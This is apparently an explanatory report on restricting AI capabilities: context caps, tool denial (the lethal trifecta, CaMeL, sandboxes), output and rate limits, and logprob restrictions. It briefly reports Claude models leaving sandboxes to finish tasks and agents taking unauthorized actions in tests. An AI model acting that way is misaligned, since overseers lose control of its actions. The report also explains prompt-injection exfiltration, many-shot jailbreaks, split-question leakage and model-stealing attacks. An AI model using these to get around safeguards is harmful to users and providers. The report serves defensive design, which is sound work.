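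A narrower restriction was also available. The basic attack needed an interface that accepts an invented record of earlier dialogue. Developers had such an interface for building their own products, but the public ChatGPT and Claude websites did not offer one. A provider can apply the same limit elsewhere by accepting only conversation records kept by its own servers. Honest developers would lose the ability to supply sample dialogues or restore an old chat, but anyone could still submit a long document. The restriction would block the basic attack but not some variants that use other formats. When Anil and colleagues changed the format of the examples, *C* changed but *α* stayed much the same, and some of the changed versions seemed to work better than the original.

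Training now looks more promising than it did in 2024. Ackerman and Panickssery trained their small model on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that ended in a proper refusal, and stripped users' text of the markers that separate one speaker from another. The combination flattened the slope of the power law, which the earlier work had failed to do. With the training alone, judges rated at least 96% of the replies to the longest attacks appropriate. Over-refusal fell, and the model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before. The main drawback was that AI judges preferred the original model's replies in ordinary long chats by more than two to one.

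The two researchers believe their training examples were more varied than those in the earlier study, but their model was also much weaker than Claude 2.0 and read far shorter prompts. For one set of harmful questions, they projected that jailbreaks would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times what the model could read. If that is right, the model's short context window was part of what prevented the jailbreaks.

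### Microsoft's limit on Bing chats

Microsoft introduced the best-known cap on conversation length for reasons unrelated to many-shot jailbreaking. In February 2023, it opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to preview users. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its intended tone. The company thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Users had been reporting "odd, even disturbing behavior", according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*.

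Microsoft then limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Within five days of the original limits, many users had asked for longer chats, and Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 a day. In its announcement, *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft also admitted that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions. The session limit reached ten turns in March, when a Microsoft executive cited steady progress with quality, as quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions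 from 8 to 10* (2023). By June 1, the limits were 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

The cap was sensible because Microsoft did not fully understand the failure, had no tested repair, and could impose the limit in a day. Search questions are usually short, so most people lost little. The first limit was a third of the length at which the trouble had appeared, which left a wide margin. By June, the limit was twice the length at which the trouble had appeared, so it could no longer have been preventing the original problem. Microsoft must have been relying on changes to the model or the product, though it published no measurements of how much they had helped.

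### When the person at risk is the user

Long conversations can also weaken safeguards even when nobody is attacking the model. In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might refer a suicidal user to a hotline at first, then much later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that Anthropic has publicly described similar difficulties. Tests of single messages can miss the problem. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) repeated long conversations 50 times with random variations and found that a model's safety on the first turn did not reliably predict its later behavior.

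A five-turn limit fits this problem badly because the user can open a new chat immediately, and the harm may build up over a much longer period than one session. The same study of long conversations cites a lawsuit over an adolescent who reportedly formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months before dying by suicide. A limit on each session would have interrupted those conversations without ending them. Cutting someone off during a crisis could also harm them.

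Clearing the conversation also removes evidence that a user may be at risk. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a test in which a user asks for everyday help over 25 turns and mentions signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in passing. In one version, the five signs come at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Under Bing's original limit, each sign would have fallen in a different session, so a model that saw only the current session could not have connected them.

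OpenAI has mostly chosen narrower measures. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, but the user can ignore it. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. The following month, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. That is a real improvement, but a failure rate of up to 5% on difficult cases still matters in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

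OpenAI later gave ChatGPT more context instead of capping it. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The summaries and new training together improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so we can't tell how often the model still fails. Users in its tests showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. The summaries do reduce privacy somewhat, because the service retains sensitive information that a fresh conversation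 would otherwise have left behind.

Anthropic lets Claude end a conversation in extreme cases. The user can then start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Because Claude judges when to end the conversation, this limit is more like a learned defense than like Bing's turn counter.

### Safety with very long windows

Developers did not go back to short context windows. By late 2025, GPT-5 accepted 400,000 tokens and Grok 4 Fast accepted two million, 500 times the norm of early 2023. Very long windows are common in 2026. Later research suggests that length still affects safety, but less regularly than the many-shot power law implies.

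Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful and harmless tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell by at least half, while GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. The agents also lost much of their ability, so fewer refusals did not necessarily mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast could not complete even the harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens. This loss of ability is not a reliable protection, since developers are working hard to make models better at using long inputs.

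Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on harmful requests, some stated outright and others only implied by the material in the prompt. Their results can be used to estimate how much a cap on context length would improve safety. On average, the models responded safely to 100% of explicit requests with no added text and 95% at 64,000 tokens. For implied requests, the averages were 52% to 60% with no added text, depending on how much the model had to infer, and 40% to 45% at 64,000 tokens.

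Most of the failure was therefore present in short prompts. Removing the extra text would have recovered 12 to 15 percentage points and left a gap of 40 to 48 points unrelated to length. More reasoning before the answer also improved refusals, but it required more computing and did not eliminate the failures.

The averages combine models that differed widely. On the implied requests that needed the most inference, the share of safe responses fell from 84% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the prompt grew, and from 92% to 78% for GPT-5.2. A developer whose model behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have a much stronger reason to restrict length than one whose model behaved like GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better than either, but a developer can find out only by testing at the lengths it intends to offer.

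### Choosing between a length cap and a narrower measure

A length cap is easiest to justify when the product doesn't need long inputs. A chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries can work with a few thousand tokens, and giving it a million adds risk for no benefit. The principle of least privilege justifies this limit even without evidence of an attack.

Whether to cap a general assistant's context length depends on test results. If safeguards hold at 50,000 tokens and fail at 200,000, or if nobody has tested them beyond 50,000, it is reasonable to stop at 50,000 until they improve. The severity of the possible harm should decide how much inconvenience is acceptable. A longer window may be worth having if it occasionally leads to an insult, but not if it makes the model more likely to help with a biological weapon. The developer should also test short prompts, since a cap doesn't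 prevent failures below the limit.

When the danger comes from one part of the input, the developer should restrict that part. An email assistant could read at most 2,000 tokens of any message from a stranger and still accept a 200-page report from its user. A provider worried about invented dialogue could refuse unverified conversation records without limiting document length. Both limits are firm, and people who rely on a long context window can still use it.

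Limiting context or conversation length is the wrong choice when safety depends on remembering what came before. When a user's distress becomes apparent over several weeks, it is better to preserve the relevant warning signs and improve how the model responds to them, even though that means trusting the model's judgment.

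## Which tools should an AI agent be denied?

A developer should deny an agent the tool that, combined with those it already has, would let a stranger cause serious harm through text the agent reads. For agents that read mail or web pages, this is usually a tool that sends information out or changes something important. Developers who review tools one at a time will often miss it.

### The lethal trifecta

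An email assistant that can both read an inbox and open web pages could leak the user's private mail, even though neither tool looks alarming on its own. The inbox holds messages from strangers alongside private mail, and a stranger's message could lead the assistant to send that mail out in a web request.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave a name to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak its user's data to anyone who can get it to read their text. If any one is missing, the theft fails, however badly the text misleads the model.

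Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data leaked, without having to make the model harder to fool.

A vendor can do this only for combinations it knows about. Many users now connect tools from different vendors through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving AI systems access to outside services. No vendor sees the whole set, so whoever assembles the agent has to check what the tools can do together.

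### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and extends it beyond data theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- A: It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change state or communicate externally.

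Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should not work on its own. Meta would require human approval of the agent's actions or some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant, and the three possible pairs turn out to be very unequal in usefulness.

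With B and C, the assistant can use private data and send mail, but it reads messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. This keeps a stranger's planted instructions from reaching the model, unless an attacker takes over a friend's account or a friend forwards a stranger's message. The user gets no help with mail from other senders, such as new customers and delivery companies, which may be the mail that takes the most time.

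With A and C, the assistant can read input from any source and send anything, but it has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Meta's example is a test environment. This setup hardly works for an email assistant, since a real inbox is full of private data.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) liked that the rule covers harms other than theft, but objected that Meta's diagram had labeled the same pair, untrusted input and the power to change state, "safe". He pointed out that an agent with both can still do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, including ones that hold no secrets. An agent without B can therefore act freely only where nothing important is at risk, such as in a sealed sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

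The reply successfully defends the rule only if developers read B that broadly. An assistant that can send mail from the user's real address has access to a sensitive system, because people act on mail from that address. An assistant that can delete the user's calendar also has access to one. A developer who took B to mean only "private data" could approve both assistants and believe that both satisfied the rule.

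With A and B, the assistant reads the whole inbox and writes drafts, but sends mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked it. This is the best choice for most people, because it keeps the reading and summarizing that they want an assistant for. The trusted recipients need to be chosen carefully, though. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that can write to anyone in the user's own organization without asking. That would keep confidential text inside the organization, but a stranger's message could still cause the assistant to ask a coworker to approve something dangerous or to ignore a security alert. The assistant should also need permission to move or delete mail, because both change state.

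Because the rule applies to a session, an agent can have all three properties at different times. In one of Meta's examples, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently switches off communication before it opens internal systems. A stranger's instructions may still be in its context window, but it can no longer send anything out. Starting a new session also works if nothing harmful carries over. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory or working files loads again every time the agent starts.

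### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is probably the clearest example of a large developer taking tools away to stop data theft. OpenAI introduced it on February 13, 2026, for its enterprise, education and healthcare versions, and began extending it to personal and small-business accounts on June 4. According to the help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting has these effects:

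- ChatGPT can read only cached copies of web pages, which may be out of date or missing.
- It may not display images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web. Users can still upload images and generate new ones.
- Deep research, which carries out long investigations on the web, and agent mode, which takes actions for the user, are both off.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot connect to the network.
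- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though it can still work on files that the user uploads.
- On personal and small-business accounts, the setting blocks live access to outside services, and changes made through connected apps, wherever these conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's finance and shopping-agent features are unavailable.

Most of these features, even the display of images, can carry data out as well as bring it in.

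OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode as deterministic. Ordinary software switches the features off, so the result does not depend on whether the model recognizes an attack. With cached browsing, for example, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, whatever the model decides. OpenAI disabled features entirely when it could not give a strong guarantee of this kind. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, praised this approach because it does not rely on another AI system that an attacker could also fool. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings must lack robust protection against a determined data thief.

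OpenAI made Lockdown Mode optional because it removes so much. The company intended it for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and says that most users do not need it. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judged that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Forcing it on everyone would make ChatGPT much less useful to people whose conversations hold nothing a thief would want.

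Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat, so someone who needs live search for one question can keep the protection in their other chats. But users must then decide which chats are sensitive, and a stranger might persuade them to turn the protection off.

OpenAI says that planted instructions can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. It also says that a risk of data theft may remain through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The mode does not restrict memory, file uploads or the sharing of conversations, and it does not affect the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

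In workplaces where an administrator manages accounts, the mode does not automatically disable every app, so the administrator has to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI's advice for doing so is useful beyond ChatGPT. Actions that only read from a trusted app are less likely to leak data, though they can supply the private data that an attacker wants to steal. Actions that write are riskier, and the risk depends on who can see the result. Adding a note to a private file may be fine, but posting a comment on a page that an outsider can read amounts to sending the outsider a message.

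### Separating planning from reading

An assistant that can never send anything is safe from many attacks but leaves a lot of work to its user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues looked for less restrictive designs. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns, which differ in what the agent gives up and what an attacker can still influence.

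| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through outside data, because the model reads none |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | The content of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that one document |
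| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second reads untrusted text and has no tools | The text that the second model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The steps taken before the removal |

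Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect plan-then-execute to limit an email assistant only slightly in most cases. If the user asks it to tell regular collaborators about a vacation, the assistant can plan in advance to look up frequent contacts, write a message and send it, because nothing in the inbox should change those steps.

Another of their sample requests shows the pattern's limits. The user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information that the sender wants. The plan is to read the email, search the mailbox for that information, and reply. If the sender asks for something confidential, the assistant can leak it while following the plan exactly. The user might not notice even when checking the draft, because an attacker can make the assistant include data in a form that people cannot see.

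CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, is also meant to deal with this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program that ordinary software runs. When the program has to interpret untrusted text, it calls a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. The program stores that model's answer in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.

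The software also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it can apply a policy, such as refusing to send private data to a recipient who has no right to it. In the example above, this check could stop the reply if the mailbox search had turned up a confidential document, even though the reply was part of the plan.

CaMeL's fixed plan is a capability restriction, because it holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of the two-model design, concludes that planted text cannot make the agent use a tool outside its plan, though it can still corrupt the answers the plan relies on.

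### What the separation costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated workplaces, banks, chat services and travel agencies. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That drop of seven percentage points is small, given that CaMeL provides a guarantee about which actions an agent can take.

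Later tests of CaMeL were less favorable. *SecureClaw* (2026), written by the developers of a rival defense, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for their own system. The developers had an interest in the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's software to run it. Peters-Gill and colleagues used a different benchmark, in which several agents cooperate on industrial maintenance questions. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

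The planning model has to write its program before it sees the tools' results, so performance depends heavily on the quality of the setup. Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable performance only after adding descriptions of the exact format of each tool's results. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks where the agent had to read something before it could know that another step was needed. An ordinary agent would take the extra step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. Stronger models generally lose less performance under CaMeL, so the loss will probably continue to shrink.

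The gain in security also depends on the model. In the AgentDojo tasks, which Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for groups of agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. The researchers warn that a stronger, adaptive attacker might succeed more often against both models. For a developer using either one, protection against such attackers is the main reason to accept CaMeL's drawbacks.

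Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL without any policies on where data may go, so their figures show only the losses caused by the fixed plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Their own agent, with its checks on, did about as well as CaMeL without them, which suggests that a better implementation could avoid much of this loss.

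Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to restrict this way. The planning model cannot see the screen, so its program has to anticipate pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that such programs needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in AgentDojo. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

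It also left a gap, because an attacker can mislead the model that reads the screen so that the program takes a path the attacker prefers, such as one that opens a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A data policy is little help, because the same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. A tool that replies to one message is much easier to limit, so developers should offer narrow tools like that where they can, rather than control of the whole screen.

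### Approval requests and firm boundaries

Meta's rule allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions. Anthropic's experience suggests that approval is weak protection when requests are frequent. Claude Code, its coding agent, originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and gave each one less attention as the number grew.

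Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. In a later experiment that Willison describes, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Claude Code's "auto mode", which uses the command classifier mentioned earlier, would have blocked 89% of these commands. People working on their own files may be more careful than paid testers, but here a learned defense did much better than human review, though it would still have let through about one dangerous command in nine.

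Approval probably works better when requests are rare and easy to understand. A user can judge a finished email to a named person more easily than the fortieth command in an hour. The effort also depends on the interface. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that checking a draft on a desktop screen is a small burden, but doing so through a voice assistant could be much harder.

Anthropic also built a sandbox for Claude Code so that most actions no longer needed approval. Inside it, the agent can read files and can write within the user's project folder, but it has no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%.

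A firm limit can give an agent more freedom. Anthropic provides a more tightly sealed environment in which Claude Code can run unattended, without approval for individual actions. Anthropic also says that an agent with read-only access to a database is suitable for far more uses than one that can change live records.

The company gives its three main agent products different levels of isolation, partly according to what their users can be expected to judge:

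| Product | Boundary | What a compromised agent could reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session, but none on the user's computer |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer, with approval for exceptions | The project folder, and more if the user approves it |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine, which acts as a separate computer within the user's own | The folders that the user has shared, and any connected services |

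Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can usually tell what a command will do. Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic thought it unreasonable to ask them to evaluate technical commands, so it gave Cowork a boundary that does not depend on what users approve. The same reasoning applies to an email assistant for the public, whose users can judge a message but not a request to contact an unfamiliar server.

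### A cap has to cover every route

A restriction on tools protects only against the routes it closes, and people regularly overlook some. The file leak in Claude Cowork showed that approving a destination grants access to every function there. In response, Anthropic added a filter inside the virtual machine that passes a request to the service only if the request carries the credentials issued for that session.

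Claude's tool for opening web pages had a similar gap. Its deterministic rules were meant to prevent the model from putting private data into a web address it had constructed. The rules worked as written, but they allowed one kind of link. In July 2026, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had used that kind of link to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed that option.

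Even a permission that looks harmless can let data leak. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, since such a message should reveal nothing to anyone else. Willison describes a report that files could leak to an outsider when the user opened one of these emails. An email assistant that can write only to its owner would therefore also need limits on what its messages can contain.

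More elaborate designs, such as CaMeL, have the same weakness. Garby and colleagues write that "a flow-tracking guarantee holds only where the tracking reaches." They found ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's data tracking, including one through ordinary software around the tracking component.

Attackers gain another route when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. It also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The first two agents had treated the outsider's text as untrusted, but the third received it as part of its instructions. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. After the change, no attack in their tests succeeded, and average task success on the maintenance benchmark fell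 by a further 3.2 percentage points.

A boundary also has to hold when there is no attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox just to finish a task, and it expects more capable models to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to close. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, agents at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions in tests during 2026, and both companies paused some work. Anthropic has since blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

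Isolation can also make an agent's activity harder to monitor. Many companies run security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious behavior. When they evaluated Claude Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of what the agent did, but it concedes that reading them afterward does not replace live monitoring. A company that must monitor its computers continuously may have to choose a less isolated agent or keep Cowork away from its most sensitive files.

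## What does limiting a model's output achieve?

A developer can limit the length of a model's answers, their technical detail, the number a user gets in a given time, or the kinds of output the model produces. Such limits protect best when the harm depends on one feature of the output that few honest users need. They protect much less when someone can collect the harmful information piece by piece.

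### Length caps and split requests

If a provider limits each answer to 500 tokens, a user can still collect up to 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel, by sending 200 requests. The cap therefore mostly inconveniences users, including honest ones who want a long report.

A model limited to yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot if someone can ask it many questions. Each answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so *n* answers can distinguish 2^*n* possibilities, and twenty are enough to reveal a six-digit passcode. The limit works well when a model answers one fixed question about each document, as in the map-reduce pattern for agents, because nobody can ask follow-up questions.

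A user can also split a harmful task into questions that look harmless. Someone planning to swindle pensioners could ask separately how pensions work and how to write a friendly letter. Many honest people ask the same questions, so a filter that checks one answer at a time has no basis for blocking either answer.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much such questions reveal. They gave a small "attacking" model multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and let it consult a larger model behind filters on both input and output. They chose questions that the filter flagged as unsafe. Their measure of leakage compares the attacking model's confidence in the correct answer before and after the consultation:

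leakage = *p*_after × log(*p*_after / *p*_before)

A rise in confidence from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as one from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases. The researchers compared split questions with an established automated jailbreak:

| Attacking model and subject | Leakage, split questions | Leakage, jailbreak | Filter flags per attack, split questions | Filter flags per attack, jailbreak |
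|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Splitting questions leaked more information in every row, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could be due to chance. A typical attack took only about six questions. Answering a quiz is much easier than building a weapon, and a real attacker would also have to know which questions to ask. Even so, the test shows that a model can help someone answer a forbidden question even when each of its replies is allowed.

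### What the leakage theorems prove

Glukhov and colleagues also asked what it would take to guarantee that an attacker learns little. They prove that if a defense ensures that any one answer leaks at most ε on average, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. That term is zero if the answers are independent, given what the attacker believed at the start. To keep the total below a limit *E*, the developer must therefore limit the leakage from each answer to *E*/*k*.

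They construct a defense that does this by sometimes staying silent. It passes on the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns nothing, where

*t* = ε / *M*, or 1 if that is smaller

and *M* is the most that one unrestricted answer could leak on average. The researchers prove that the average usefulness of the answers to honest users falls to the same fraction *t*.

Suppose the developer will tolerate total leakage equal to what one worst-case answer would cause, so that *E* = *M*. If the answers are independent and an attacker can ask six questions, the model may answer each with a probability of one in six. If the attacker can ask 100, the probability falls to 1%. A chemistry assistant with that limit would leave about 99 in 100 questions unanswered, and nobody would use it.

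A further theorem covers every defense that meets the leakage limit, including more refined ones than random silence. Roughly, under any such defense, honest users can learn little from an answer if what they want to know is close to what the attacker wants to know. The defense may therefore deprive a chemist of a lot of useful information, but it need not affect someone asking about poetry.

These results limit what a developer can guarantee, but they don't show that every split request succeeds. The total *k*ε is the most an attacker could learn, and a real attacker may learn much less. To apply the defense, a developer would need a list of harmful questions and an estimate of what attackers already believe, which is hardly possible for a general assistant. The most practical lesson is that the number of questions matters, and a provider can at least try to control it.

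### When a rate limit helps

A rate limit caps *n*, the number of requests each account can make. If each response can be up to *L* tokens long, an attacker with *a* accounts can still collect *anL* tokens, so the limit works only if extra accounts are hard to get. It also works only if the harmful project needs far more requests than honest users make. A rate limit can't stop an attack that takes six questions, because an assistant that allowed only five would be useless.

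Some attacks need enormous numbers of requests. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of OpenAI's model babbage with up to 40 million requests, for about $12. Limited to 10,000 requests a day, one account would need almost 11 years to send that many, but 4,000 accounts could do it in a day. The researchers note that a provider would have to pool records of all users' requests to catch one person posing as many users, and that this could seriously harm privacy.

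Verifying users' identities makes extra accounts harder to get, but many people reach a model through another company's app, so the provider may see thousands of users as a single customer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* asks developers of such apps to send a stable, privacy-preserving identifier for each user. These identifiers could help OpenAI distinguish one very heavy user from many light ones, but they would not reveal that two identifiers belong to the same person.

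Rate limits also help prevent harms that come from volume. An email assistant that can send only ten messages an hour can't spam a user's entire address book before anyone notices. The limit doesn't prevent harms that take only one message, such as sending the chief executive an unauthorized resignation letter.

### Restricting probability outputs

Carlini and colleagues' attack led to a narrower restriction than a rate limit. Before a language model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Some providers let developers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually as logarithms called "logprobs". Some also let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a control called "logit bias". The attack combined these two features to recover part of the model.

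Researchers spent under $20 to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, except for a mathematical transformation they could not determine. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is how many numbers it uses internally to represent its state at each token. They estimated that recovering the final layer of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had permitted the tests and confirmed the sizes.

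The immediate damage was small. One layer is a minor part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest. But nobody had taken precise information of this kind from a deployed language model before, and companies keep such details secret.

The team notified providers in December 2023. Google changed its service after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited requests that combined logprobs with logit bias. According to the team's accompanying post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), this made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. The paper puts the increase at about tenfold, so a $12 attack might have cost $120. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

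This narrow cap was a modest success. It affected only developers who used both features in the same request, and people who only wanted text from the model noticed nothing. Logit bias has legitimate uses, such as keeping answers in a required format or imitating the effect of further training. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would have prevented their attack and preserved some of those uses.

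OpenAI has since limited its models' output further. Its guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs whenever a model reasons before answering. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, so that model offers no logprobs. The guide doesn't explain why, and the reason may be technical rather than a concern about theft. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes using logprobs to judge how far to trust a model's answers, and losing that check after switching to GPT-5 mini. Such a loss could make a product less safe if nothing equally good replaces the check.

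Outsiders also use probabilities to check on providers. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, wants providers to keep offering logprobs so that customers can verify that a model has not changed without notice, especially for open-weight and less advanced models, where theft is not a threat. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, found that 20 values from a single request reveal how precisely a model stores the scores behind its answers. No rate limit could prevent that leak, so a provider who wants to keep this secret has to withhold or blur the values. But customers could use the same information to detect a switch to a cheaper, less precise version of the model.

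### Preset voices and Grok's image limits

A developer can also rule out a whole kind of output. OpenAI's speech products offer ordinary users a set of preset voices, so a fraudster can't simply request the voice of a victim's daughter. The menu strictly limits what users can select, but a model that generates sound directly might still drift into imitating a voice it has heard, and catching that would take a classifier. The restriction also hurts people who are losing their speech and want an assistant to preserve their own voice.

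The image limits on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had to separate forbidden pictures from permitted ones. In summer 2025, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Desmarais, Euronews, 2026). Around the turn of the year, users of Musk's social network X used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

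*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from the Grok account, reported on January 3, that promised urgent fixes. The following week, xAI limited image generation and editing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). On X, the tools were then mainly available to paying subscribers, which restricted who could make the images rather than what the system could produce.

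On January 14, X announced that "technological measures" would stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to the German broadcaster DW. This limit on output applied to all users. X also blocked the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal.

Pressure from regulators probably contributed a lot to this. Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked Grok, and California announced an investigation on the day of X's statement, as the US broadcaster PBS reported. The geographic block followed local law, so it did not protect people in places without a relevant law.

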